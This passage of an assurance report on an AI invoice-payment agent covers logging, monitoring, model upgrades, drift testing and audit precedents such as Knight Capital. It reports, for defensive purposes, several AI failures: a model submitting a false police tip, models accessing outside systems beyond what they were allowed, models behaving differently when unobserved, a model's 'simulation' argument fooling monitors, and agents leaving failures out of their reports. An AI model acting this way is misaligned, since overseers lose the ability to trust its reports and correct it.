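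This is a weak comparison, because the researchers designed the simpler system never to look again. They acknowledge that a fresh policy check just before each action could catch many of the same changes. Two of the four authors also give email addresses at runctrl.ai, which may indicate a commercial interest. The more useful part for an auditor is their account of what the controller's records can establish:

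| Question about a decision | Can the records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Were all the required facts present? | Yes, for the requirements someone declared |
| Where did each fact come from? | Yes |
| Did the agent's statements agree with the recorded facts? | Yes |
| Was the decision right? | No |

If the software misreads an amount, every replay will repeat the wrong decision. If nobody listed the account number among the facts behind an approval, changing the number won't cancel the approval. The records also omit changes that haven't reached the log and payments that bypassed the controller.

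Bhadane and colleagues also separate facts from an agent's statements about them. In their insurance example, software finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines and the agent summarises them as "one material issue". If the log keeps only the summary, nobody can later discover the discrepancy. The invoice company should store each tool result in full and label the agent's summary as the agent's own statement.

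### A false tip to the police

Even a good log is useful only if someone examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

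On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and that they then found it in their records, marked as spam.

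The tip therefore went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The evidence was in Anthropic's logs throughout, so finding it sooner would have required someone to look for this kind of action, not better logging.

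The instructions were also incomplete. They barred Claude from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A search for breaches of those instructions might have missed the tip, because someone would first have had to decide that a false tip is destructive. An audit that only compares actions with written rules has the same weakness, so someone should also read a sample of ordinary runs and look for harm that the rules don't cover.

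For the invoice company, the loss depends on how long a fault goes undetected. A fault that causes one wrong payment of £400 a day costs £2,800 if the company finds it after 7 days and £28,800 if it finds it after 72 days, well over the £20,000 that the committee accepted for the quarter. The assurance case should therefore state how quickly the company will detect a wrong payment. Internal audit can test that figure by arranging a wrong payment to an account the company owns, without warning the people who monitor the agent, and timing how long they take to report it.

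Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The invoice company could adopt a similar rule before it has an incident. If the monitoring staff miss a planted payment, the agent would stop paying invoices until the staff pass a new test.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Reading the agent's own summary is the easiest way to monitor it, but the summary may omit what the company needs to know. For example, an invoice agent might fail to open a purchase order, pay the invoice anyway and report, without saying anything false, that it had processed everything.

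The company can catch failed tool calls that the agent leaves out of its report by having a program check the report against every failed call in the gateway's log. The share of failed calls left out is useful to track.

An agent's explanation of *why* it did something is even weaker evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first report, in July, concluded that the models had done this because they believed the targets were simulated. The company now regrets relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

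In later work, when researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly behaved the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questioning, it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An agent's answers after an incident may suggest where to look in the log, but they should not be treated as proof of what happened.

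### What a clean record can hide

Suppose the invoice agent makes 50,000 payments in its first quarter with no reported incidents. If only ten of the invoices contained a planted instruction, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% on such invoices. The company should therefore report the number of dangerous cases beside the number of failures.

Some failures may also have gone unseen. For example, a supplier that is paid twice has little reason to report it. The scope of a search can also affect the count. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. That result is much stronger evidence than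 an absence of reported incidents, because a reader can see how much the company examined.

Even so, the final stage of that search used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and a monitor can share a weakness with the agent it watches. Anthropic tested for this with monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A company that uses a model as a monitor could run it twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only the tool calls and their results, and have a person examine any disagreement.

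A control and the dashboard that monitors it can share a fault even when both are ordinary software. In March, the invoice company's totals program left out an unconfirmed payment. A dashboard using the same program's figures would have shown no breach at the time. To find such breaches, the company should total each supplier's payments from the bank statement, using a program that shares no code with the control, and check for a named approver wherever the total exceeds £10,000.

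## Model upgrades: what changes, and how to design controls for them

A quarter's records are evidence about the agent that produced them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that management should not carry that evidence over when the company replaces the model, even if the instructions, tools and control code stay the same.

### One set of rules, three models

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of three open models obeyed the same written rules under pressure. The models made 96 compliance decisions from 12 regulated domains, choosing from a list of options each time, and a follow-up message then challenged each choice. In most runs the prompt also included a persona ("Rules are non-negotiable") and three invented memories of resisting pressure. With repeats and variations, there were 5,760 runs.

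| Model | Promised strong compliance | Complied after the challenge | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% | +1.2 points (not significant) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Gemma differed significantly from GLM (3.3 points) and DeepSeek (2.5 points), but GLM and DeepSeek did not differ significantly (0.7 points). Rerunning the same model changed its rate by at most 0.8 points. The 2.5-point difference is marginal because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Another model also judged all the answers.

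The first column of results is the most useful to a committee. It shows how the models answered when the researchers asked, before each scenario, how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. All three models promised strong compliance every time, so asking a new model whether it will follow the company's rules is useless as a test.

The last column matters for any instruction the company has measured and counted as a control. The persona and memories helped Gemma and had no detectable effect on the other two, so an instruction that works with the old model may do nothing with the new one. Kang and colleagues also added a note that the infrastructure had changed and that the agent should hold to its principles, but it made no significant difference.

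Even with a difference of only 0.7 points, a company that switched between GLM and DeepSeek could see a steady average while many individual decisions changed. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. The two would disagree in 0.7% of cases if DeepSeek failed only where GLM did, but in 11.7% if they never failed on the same decision.

### Inherited notes and changed formats

An agent may also inherit notes that the previous model wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model turned 48 invented histories into notes and into records with fixed fields, and both models then answered questions from both sets.

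| Format | Model answering | From its own memory | From the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Qwen did worse with Llama's notes because Llama had left out more facts. The two shifts nearly cancel, so an average over both directions would have hidden them. The fixed fields had an advantage because the researchers designed them around the kinds of events that the questions covered. Still, a fact that affects payments, such as the date a supplier confirmed a new account, belongs in a field of the supplier's record and not in the agent's prose.

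The company should also keep the original history. When Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite inherited notes without the history, the rewritten notes never reached 90% of the accuracy of fresh notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space every time.

A model upgrade can also change the format of the output. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, with three to five runs each. Authentication and database functions stayed stable across versions, but structured data did not. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer, another returned JavaScript instead of Python, and several returned empty data where an older model had filled it in. A database function also passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test the next. The researchers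 suspect an unannounced change by the vendor, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness explains the result equally well.

### A dated name that gave opposite results

Vendors offer dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that customers can stay on a fixed version. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that this version changed anyway. In the experiment, an agent tried different styles of answer, GPT-4o judged them, and the agent shifted towards the styles that won. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another, using a measure on which 0 means not at all and anything above 0.5 is strong. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, but eight runs in June all gave exactly 0. Liu writes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

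The difference between the two months is far too large to be chance, but that doesn't show what caused it. The requests went through a reseller, api2d, which could have sent them to another model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether the advertised model was answering. One reseller's "Gemini 2.5 Flash" scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for the real model. The paper doesn't name the resellers, so it isn't evidence against api2d in particular, but it makes substitution a serious possibility.

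The exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment. The agent picks its styles partly at random, so two training sessions should rarely end in exactly the same place, whichever model is judging. Exact zeros in every run would be expected if the verdicts never reached the program, perhaps because the requests had failed. Liu excludes a different GPT-4o result, also of exact zeros, as a data artefact.

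The strongest evidence against an update is a rerun in the same paper. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated version through another service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned. An update could explain this only if OpenAI had reversed it within weeks, so a problem on the api2d route is a better explanation than a change to GPT-4o. Liu calls the rerun an official replication in one passage but states in another that nobody attempted one.

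Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that silent changes happen in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints and recorded the probabilities of the first fragment of each reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, nearly all of which served open models. The method can detect a single step of further training and costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it can't show whether a change matters to the customer.

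Many endpoints don't reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in these endpoints using only the text of their replies. Its developers ran the method on 131 endpoints. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare replies to a fixed set of prompts over time. They note that an endpoint can pass every ordinary health check while its weights, hardware or routing change.

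### How unchanged code comes to have a different effect

Suppose the invoice company never noticed that its first control allows split payments. The old model always makes one payment per invoice, so the control refers every invoice above the limit. Then the company upgrades the model. A haulier sends an invoice for two deliveries at £7,100 each, £14,200 in total. The new model pays for each delivery separately, and the control allows both payments.

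The control program has the same hash as before, passes the same tests, and gives the same decisions when an auditor re-executes old requests. But those checks cover only half of what determines a payment. If $M$ is the model, which turns an invoice $x$ into payment requests, and $C$ is the control, which decides on them, then:

$$\text{outcome}(x) = C(M(x))$$

Replacing the model $M$ can change the outcome even when the control code $C$ stays the same. The clean record before the upgrade was evidence about the model and the controls together. The "right rule" claim was already false then, but nobody could see this from the record because the old model paid invoices whole.

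The format changes that Chishti and colleagues observed could do the same damage in another way. If the old model always rewrote German amounts as plain numbers and the new one copies them unchanged, the control will start to misread the amounts.

An upgrade can also make a control stricter. If the new model combines four £3,000 invoices from one supplier into a single £12,000 payment, the control refers that payment.

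### Keep authority outside the model

The company can reduce the risk from a model upgrade by making the control depend as little as possible on how the model phrases its requests. Engineers should list the ways the control relies on the old model's behavior and replace each with a check in the gateway.

| Habit of the old model | Check that makes the habit unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Pays each invoice in one payment | Refer any payment that differs from the invoice's unpaid balance |
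| Writes amounts as plain numbers in pounds | Reject an amount in any other format |
| Uses the account number on file | Take the account number from the supplier's record and ignore the one in the tool call |
| Waits when a payment is pending | Block further payments on that invoice until someone decides |

The control should not rely on the model's labels either. If the gateway skips a check for invoices that the model labels "routine", upgrading the model can change which invoices are checked.

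### Pin and record the whole configuration

FINOS's *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, an entry in a catalogue of threats from a financial-sector open-source body, recommends that firms pin an explicit model version, record it, and validate again after material changes. A model's name is only one line of the record. For the invoice agent, the full list might be:

```
model          dated name, and the company that supplies the connection
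interface      API version, and the settings sent with each request
instructions   hashes of the system prompt and the tool descriptions
harness        program hash
control        program hash and policy hash
memory         format, and the model that wrote each note
search index   the software version that built it
monitors       model and prompt of anything that grades or watches
```

The first line includes the supplier because of the problem with resellers. The interface can also change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version of 21 October 2026 removed the temperature setting, and requests that include it now return an error.

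The search index is on the list because a partial upgrade can go unnoticed. Agents often search their stored documents by comparing numerical codes that a separate model calculates. When Goyal and Ray moved a whole index to a newer version of that model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When they moved only half the documents, accuracy rose by 5.0 points and the system gave no error message.

The gateway should then treat any configuration it does not recognise as unapproved:

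```
if the running configuration is unknown or not on the approved list:
    refer every payment to a person
otherwise:
    apply the payment rules
```

Ordinary software should calculate the hashes, since a model's statement about its own version is not reliable. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes comparing the prompt's hash with the registered one at every call and suspending the agent if they differ. This catches unregistered edits to the prompt but misses unannounced changes by the vendor, which alter none of the company's hashes, so the company also needs one of the detectors described above.

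### Recorded cases and the decision diff

To find out what an upgrade changes, the company needs a library of recorded cases, each with an expected decision that the accounts team has approved. Without expected decisions, comparing the old and new models could show only that they differ, not which is right. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects recent conditions. The permanent set makes versions comparable, and the fresh one covers problems nobody had thought of when the library began.

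They also define a drift statistic, the share of requests $x$ for which the type of outcome changes between versions:

$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here $g$ is the outcome type, which for an invoice is paid, referred or rejected. Suppose the library has 1,000 invoices, with a much higher proportion of difficult ones than the company normally receives, and engineers run both configurations on all of them with a simulated bank.

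| | New: paid | New: referred | New: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: paid | 846 | 12 | 2 | 860 |
| Old: referred | 9 | 101 | 0 | 110 |
| Old: rejected | 1 | 2 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 856 | 115 | 29 | 1,000 |

The totals hardly move. The old configuration pays 86.0% of the invoices and the new one 85.6%. But 26 invoices have a different outcome, so $D$ is 2.6%. The decision diff is the list of those 26, and someone has to read it against the expected decisions:

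| Change | Invoices | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Referred → paid | 7 | Above £10,000, and the new model split them |
| Referred → paid | 2 | Ordinary invoices that the old model had referred needlessly |
| Paid → referred | 8 | Changed bank details that the old model had missed |
| Paid → referred | 4 | Ordinary invoices, so only extra work |
| Paid → rejected | 2 | Duplicates that the old model had paid |
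| Rejected → paid | 1 | A duplicate that the old model had caught |
| Rejected → referred | 2 | Unclear invoices that a person should see |

The seven split invoices are a reason to stop the upgrade, even though the new configuration scores slightly better overall, with 14 of these cases right against the old one's 12. If the library contains 70 invoices above £10,000, the new model splits a tenth of them. The company receives about 240 such invoices a quarter, so it should expect about 24 to be paid without a second approval. Its assurance case allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening even once.

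Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each category of risk, which prevents this kind of offsetting. The invoice company could tolerate a few extra referrals of ordinary invoices but no missed approvals.

The statistic ignores changes in content when the outcome type stays the same, a limitation that Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Both configurations paid 846 of the invoices, but the new one might have sent three of those payments to a different supplier. The diff should also compare the amount, the account and the number of payments, which would bring the list to 29.

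Some differences are due to chance. To estimate how many, engineers should first run the old configuration twice and compare the results, as Kang and colleagues did with their models. If eight invoices change between those runs, perhaps a third of the 26 that changed under the new configuration are noise. Running each changed invoice ten more times on both configurations will usually show which changes are noise.

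Engineers then add a check that a payment must equal the invoice's unpaid balance. The check refers the seven split invoices and the duplicate, since a paid invoice has no balance left. A solver can compare the old and new policies over all possible requests, but the engineers must also run the library again, because a recording can't show what the model does after a refusal. If nothing else changes, 19 invoices have a different outcome type and $D$ falls to 1.9%.

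### Release in stages

The new configuration should next process live invoices without authority to act on them. The old one makes the payments, while the gateway only records the new one's requests. In two weeks the new configuration would process about 7,700 invoices, which is enough to find common faults. But only about 37 of them would be above £10,000, and a model that splits one large invoice in a hundred would have about a 69% chance of splitting none of those. The library has a higher share of difficult cases, so it is the better test for rare faults.

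The company can then give the new configuration a small share of real payments. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, its guidance for cloud customers, suggests starting at 5% to 10% of traffic. This stage tests whether the connections, logs and alerts work, and limits the damage if they don't. It gives almost no evidence about the payment limit, because at 5% the new model would handle about 385 invoices in two weeks, of which perhaps two would be above the limit.

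Both configurations must use the same running total for each supplier. If they kept separate totals during the staged release, each could pay a supplier £10,000 without a second approval, for a combined £20,000.

Before full release, someone with authority should approve the differences themselves. The approver needs a plain-language list of changed invoices, with the reason for accepting each change, and the approval should name the exact configuration. In the example, the company would be accepting four needless referrals to catch eight changed bank accounts, a tradeoff that a non-programmer can judge more easily than a score.

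The company also needs a way to roll back an upgrade. AWS advises designating a proven version as the baseline, since the most recent version may be only an hour old. It recommends automating the rollback, completing it within five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter.

If an agent makes payments, restoring the old model does not recover money that the new one has sent. The old model will also read notes that the new one wrote, and Goyal and Ray found that swapping models can help in one direction and harm in the other. The company should copy the agent's memory before the release and test restoring the old model with the newer notes in place.

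### Authority that lapses with its evidence

An upgrade affects only some of the evidence in the assurance case. A solver's result about the payment policy still holds, because no model was involved in it. The compliance rates, test results and live records describe the old model, which is no longer in use. The company can set out in advance which events, called revalidation triggers, suspend which claims.

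| Trigger | Claim it suspends | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new system prompt | Tolerable remainder | Case library, statistical tests, trial without authority |
| Alarm from a change detector | None until the case library has run | Case library, the same day |
| New tool, login or script | Complete mediation | List of routes to the bank, attempted payments |
| New policy or control code | Right rule, correct code, same code | Approved examples, solver's check, build record |
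| More partial payments or fewer referrals than usual | Tolerable remainder | Review of the affected invoices |

The last trigger needs well-chosen measures. If the new model split 24 large invoices a quarter, weekly referrals would fall from about 18 to 17, which nobody would notice. But the number of payments that don't match an invoice would rise from zero to 48 a quarter, and a simple program could report the first such payment.

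A table of triggers is ineffective if the agent keeps making payments while someone updates the document. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that software applies before each consequential action. Every mandatory check, called a gate, must pass, and a result of "fail" or "unknown" blocks the action. An approval is valid only for the versions of the context, rule, component, input and output that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if any of them changes before the action. If the contract requires a human review and no qualified reviewer can complete it in time, the agent must wait or stop.

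The controller by Bhadane and colleagues similarly cancels an approval when the facts behind it change. Under Zabolotnii's contract, a change of software version also cancels it. At the invoice company, a £14,200 payment that a manager approved on Monday would need approving again if the company switched models on Tuesday.

A committee could easily make the mistake of relying on a dashboard that combines warning signs into one weighted score. For example, if a release system gives three warnings weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6, no single warning can block anything, however serious it is. In Zabolotnii's test of a coding agent, a rule with these numbers let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, while the contract let through none. For yes-or-no warnings, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted score always matches the strict rule, under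 which any one warning blocks the action, only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At such a threshold, the differences between the weights no longer affect the decision.

The contract got its perfect result on cases that Zabolotnii had written and already used to improve the checks. When another vendor's model wrote 79 faulty actions without seeing the checks, the contract let through 35. Some of those were outside the checks' intended scope, but the checks still missed 16 of 62 within it, and a strict rule for combining checks can't make up for a missing check.

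The evidence for versioned approvals is weaker. Zabolotnii wrote 18 test scenarios. The full contract gave the intended result in all of them, and a variant that kept old approvals after a change did so in 13. In a later test of 72 simulated attempts to merge code, a separately written system with the same features did as well as the contract. Versioning approvals seems sound, then, but there's no sign that a company needs this particular framework to do it. Zabolotnii also hasn't measured the burden of refusals in real use.

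### What suspension costs

Narayanan and Nagaraj take the strictest position on upgrades. When a vendor releases a new version of the underlying model, they would suspend the agent at once, discard its baseline of normal behaviour, and reinstate it only after it passes validation again. They allow no waiver for agents in the upper two of their three risk tiers. They tested their monitoring in a simulation with synthetic data, which doesn't show what the suspensions would cost.

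The invoice company makes 50,000 payments a quarter, or about 790 each working day. If a person needs three minutes for each, five people would have to cover a full suspension of the agent. Two weeks would take about 395 hours and cost about £12,000 at £30 an hour, plus any penalties for late payment. The suspension could also make the company less safe if tired staff approve invoices that the agent would have questioned.

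A planned upgrade rarely requires suspending the agent, because the old configuration can keep running, with its evidence still valid, until the new one is ready. Suspension needs to be considered when the model changes without warning or the old model is no longer available.

Automatically suspending the agent at every alarm for an unannounced change would be excessive. Chauvin and colleagues found about one to two suspected changes per endpoint per year at several hosting companies, and their detector can react to changes far too small to affect a payment. The company can easily run the case library the same day instead. The agent can continue if the diff shows only the usual noise, but the company should suspend it immediately if the diff shows a missed approval.

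Retirements are harder, because the vendor sets the date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but on 14 October it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January. If a committee accepted a case for January to March that relied on any of these three models, the model would be unavailable within weeks.

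A committee that meets quarterly may not meet between a 60-day notice and the model's retirement. It should check the published retirement dates before it accepts a case, and set the approval to expire before the earliest one. It can also approve the tests and thresholds for the next upgrade in advance and delegate the decision to someone who can act within days. The company could keep a second model tested and ready, ideally from another vendor. It would pay for two sets of tests, but would have a fallback once the old model is gone. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and a company that runs an open model on its own machines is never forced to upgrade.

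Narayanan and Nagaraj are right to refuse waivers, because management may well ask to skip the tests when a retirement date is close. But a company can insist on the tests without stopping every payment. If the gateway itself confirms that an invoice is unpaid, matches a purchase order and goods receipt, goes to an unchanged account and keeps the supplier within its limit, the safety of that payment depends very little on the model. An untested model could make such payments while people handle the rest. If 70% of invoices qualify, the company needs two reviewers instead of five until the new evidence is ready.

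## What auditors and supervisors accept for automated controls

Auditors of company accounts have long had to decide how far they can rely on a year-old test of software. The nearest precedent for an agent's coded controls is *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those auditors must follow it when they give an opinion on a company's controls over financial reporting. A risk committee does not have to, but the standard's reasoning about unchanged programs is useful to any company.

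### Relying on last year's test

The method is called benchmarking. An auditor tests an automated control once, and the result becomes the baseline. In later years the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, on two conditions:

1. The company has effective general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and the auditor continues to test them.
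2. The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

The justification is that human error doesn't usually cause a fully automated control to fail. A clerk who checks every invoice against the limit in March may miss some in April, but a program makes the same comparison each time.

The first condition is the harder one to meet. Suppose any engineer at the invoice company can edit the live server and nothing records the edits. Even if the control program matches the baseline at the end of the year, someone could have raised the limit in June and restored it in September. The auditor therefore needs evidence about who can change the program, who approves each change, and whether the approved version is the one that runs.

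An unchanged program can also give wrong results if the data it uses is wrong. The standard's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. The payment policy depends in the same way on the supplier list and on the program that adds up each supplier's payments.

A baseline eventually goes out of date. AS 2201 sets no interval for renewing it, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes three years as generally appropriate and notes that some controls in high-risk areas, such as revenue, are not eligible for baselining. When deciding whether to renew a baseline, the auditor has to consider the consequences of an error and whether the business has changed. For example, a control designed for a file of positive amounts stops working once the company starts posting credits to that file. The payment policy had the same weakness when a refund made a supplier's total negative.

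Under the standard, auditors also have to test a control directly to conclude that it works. Finding no errors in the accounts is not enough. A quarter without a wrong payment would therefore not count as a test of the £10,000 limit.

The committee should be careful about relying on the external auditor's opinion. Auditors look for weaknesses that could lead to a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. One £14,200 payment without a second approval is unlikely to be material at a company that makes 50,000 payments a quarter. The auditor may therefore never have tested this control, and the committee can ask whether it did.

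### The policy engine passes, the hosted model does not

The table applies the reasoning behind benchmarking to both parts of the invoice agent. The last row is not among the factors in AS 2201, presumably because ordinary programs meet it by default.

| What the auditor needs | Payment policy in the gateway | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| A defined program that contains the control | Yes, the policy and the engine | No. The behaviour depends on the whole model and its prompt |
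| Few changes between periods | The company decides | The vendor decides |
| Evidence that nothing has changed | A hash logged with each decision | A dated name, which the customer has to take on trust |
| Effective controls over changes | The company's own, which internal audit can test | The vendor's, which the customer usually can't inspect |
| A test result that applies to later cases | Yes. The same inputs give the same decision | Only as an estimated rate |

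AS 2201 mentions a report of the compilation dates of live programs as possible evidence that they have not changed. The policy engine's hash is stronger evidence than the standard requires, because a compilation date shows when a program was built but not what went into it.

However, benchmarking is most useful for tests that are slow to repeat. It saves very little time here, because the company can rerun the solver's check and the table of approved examples in seconds. The company should rerun both at every audit and spend its time on access rights, change approvals and the facts that the policy uses.

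A model upgrade can also invalidate a control's baseline, even if the control's code has not changed. The first payment control worked as long as the model made one payment per invoice, just as the control in the PCAOB's example worked as long as all amounts were positive. An auditor should therefore treat the model that makes the requests as one of the business factors that may have changed.

Under AS 2201, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when program changes are very unlikely, for instance because the vendor does not let customers see or modify the source code. Traditional purchased software runs on the customer's computers, so locking the code prevents most changes. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can replace it overnight, so the same restriction doesn't make changes unlikely.

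An open model on the company's own machines could meet the no-change condition, because the company can use a hash of the model's parameters to check that they have not changed. Even then, the baseline would be weaker evidence than it is for code. If a program refers payments of £10,001 and £14,200, an auditor can read the code and see that it treats every amount in between the same way. The auditor cannot do this for a model that has matched 300 invoices to the right suppliers, because nobody can read a rule in the model that covers the next invoice.

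The standard's rules on service organisations fit a hosted model better. Service organisations are outside firms whose services form part of a company's information system, such as a payroll provider. The company's auditor may use a report from the provider's own auditor, but to count as evidence that the controls operated effectively, the report must include tests of their operation, not just a description of them. The company's auditor also has to consider the report's scope and results, the period it covers, and the other auditor's competence and independence.

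Suppose the model vendor has such a report for the year to 30 September 2026, and the committee's approval runs from 1 January 2027. The auditor should ask management what has changed at the vendor since September, and may need more evidence if the vendor has released a new version or reported errors. The report might also list vendor controls that work only if customers take certain steps, such as restricting access to their accounts. The auditor would then check that the invoice company has taken those steps.

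Even a good report would only cover matters such as how the vendor approves and records changes, not how often the model picks the wrong supplier. To measure that error rate, the company could adapt another procedure from AS 2201, in which a customer independently repeats some of the provider's work. Accounts staff would match a random sample of invoices to suppliers without seeing the agent's answers, and the auditor would check that they had done it properly.

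### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

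The software, called SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The failure had been developing for years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
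3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the installation.
4. At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.
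5. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete.
6. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven good servers. The switch then turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's loss works out at roughly $10 million a minute.

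In the terms of the invoice company's assurance case, the "same code" claim failed first. An auditor who compared the approved program with the one on a single randomly chosen server would have found a match seven times out of eight, so the check has to cover every machine that can make a decision.

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, and none compared the orders that left SMARS with the orders that had gone in. The invoice agent resembles SMARS because it can turn one invoice into several payments. Checking the invoice on arrival would not catch the extra payments, but the gateway would, because after the model has acted it checks that each payment equals the invoice's unpaid balance.

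Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but the limit was in practice a written rule, because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Staff had to notice a breach on a monitoring screen that raised no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's attempted repair shows the risk of rolling back to old code. That code had been harmless while no order used the old switch, but by 1 August customers' orders were using it. The invoice company should therefore test its rollback with current inputs and stop payments before starting one. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A committee can settle this beforehand by naming the people who may stop the agent without approval.

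### What the SEC found in Knight's paperwork

Knight's compliance department had already reviewed the firm's controls in 2011, with business and technology staff, and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's market access rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so it could have been accurate about every control it listed and still have missed the danger.

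The later reviews relied on a written description of Knight's controls that left out important trading systems, and staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. Staff also disagreed about whether some reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to record that it existed.

In an earlier incident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. After a wrong payment, the invoice company should review every route to the bank, not only the one that failed.

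Finally, the market access rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply with it. Knight's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The wording was a drafting mistake, and the chief executive believed the certificate covered the controls themselves, but the SEC still treated it as a violation. A risk committee can easily receive an assurance case with the same substitution, where the weaker claim "engineers follow a review process for policy changes" replaces "the policy refers every payment above the limit". Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

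The market access rule is legally binding on brokers. In the first enforcement action under it, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure cost the firm, so the loss was a far stronger reason than the penalty to check the eighth server.

### Yearly validation and changes approved in advance

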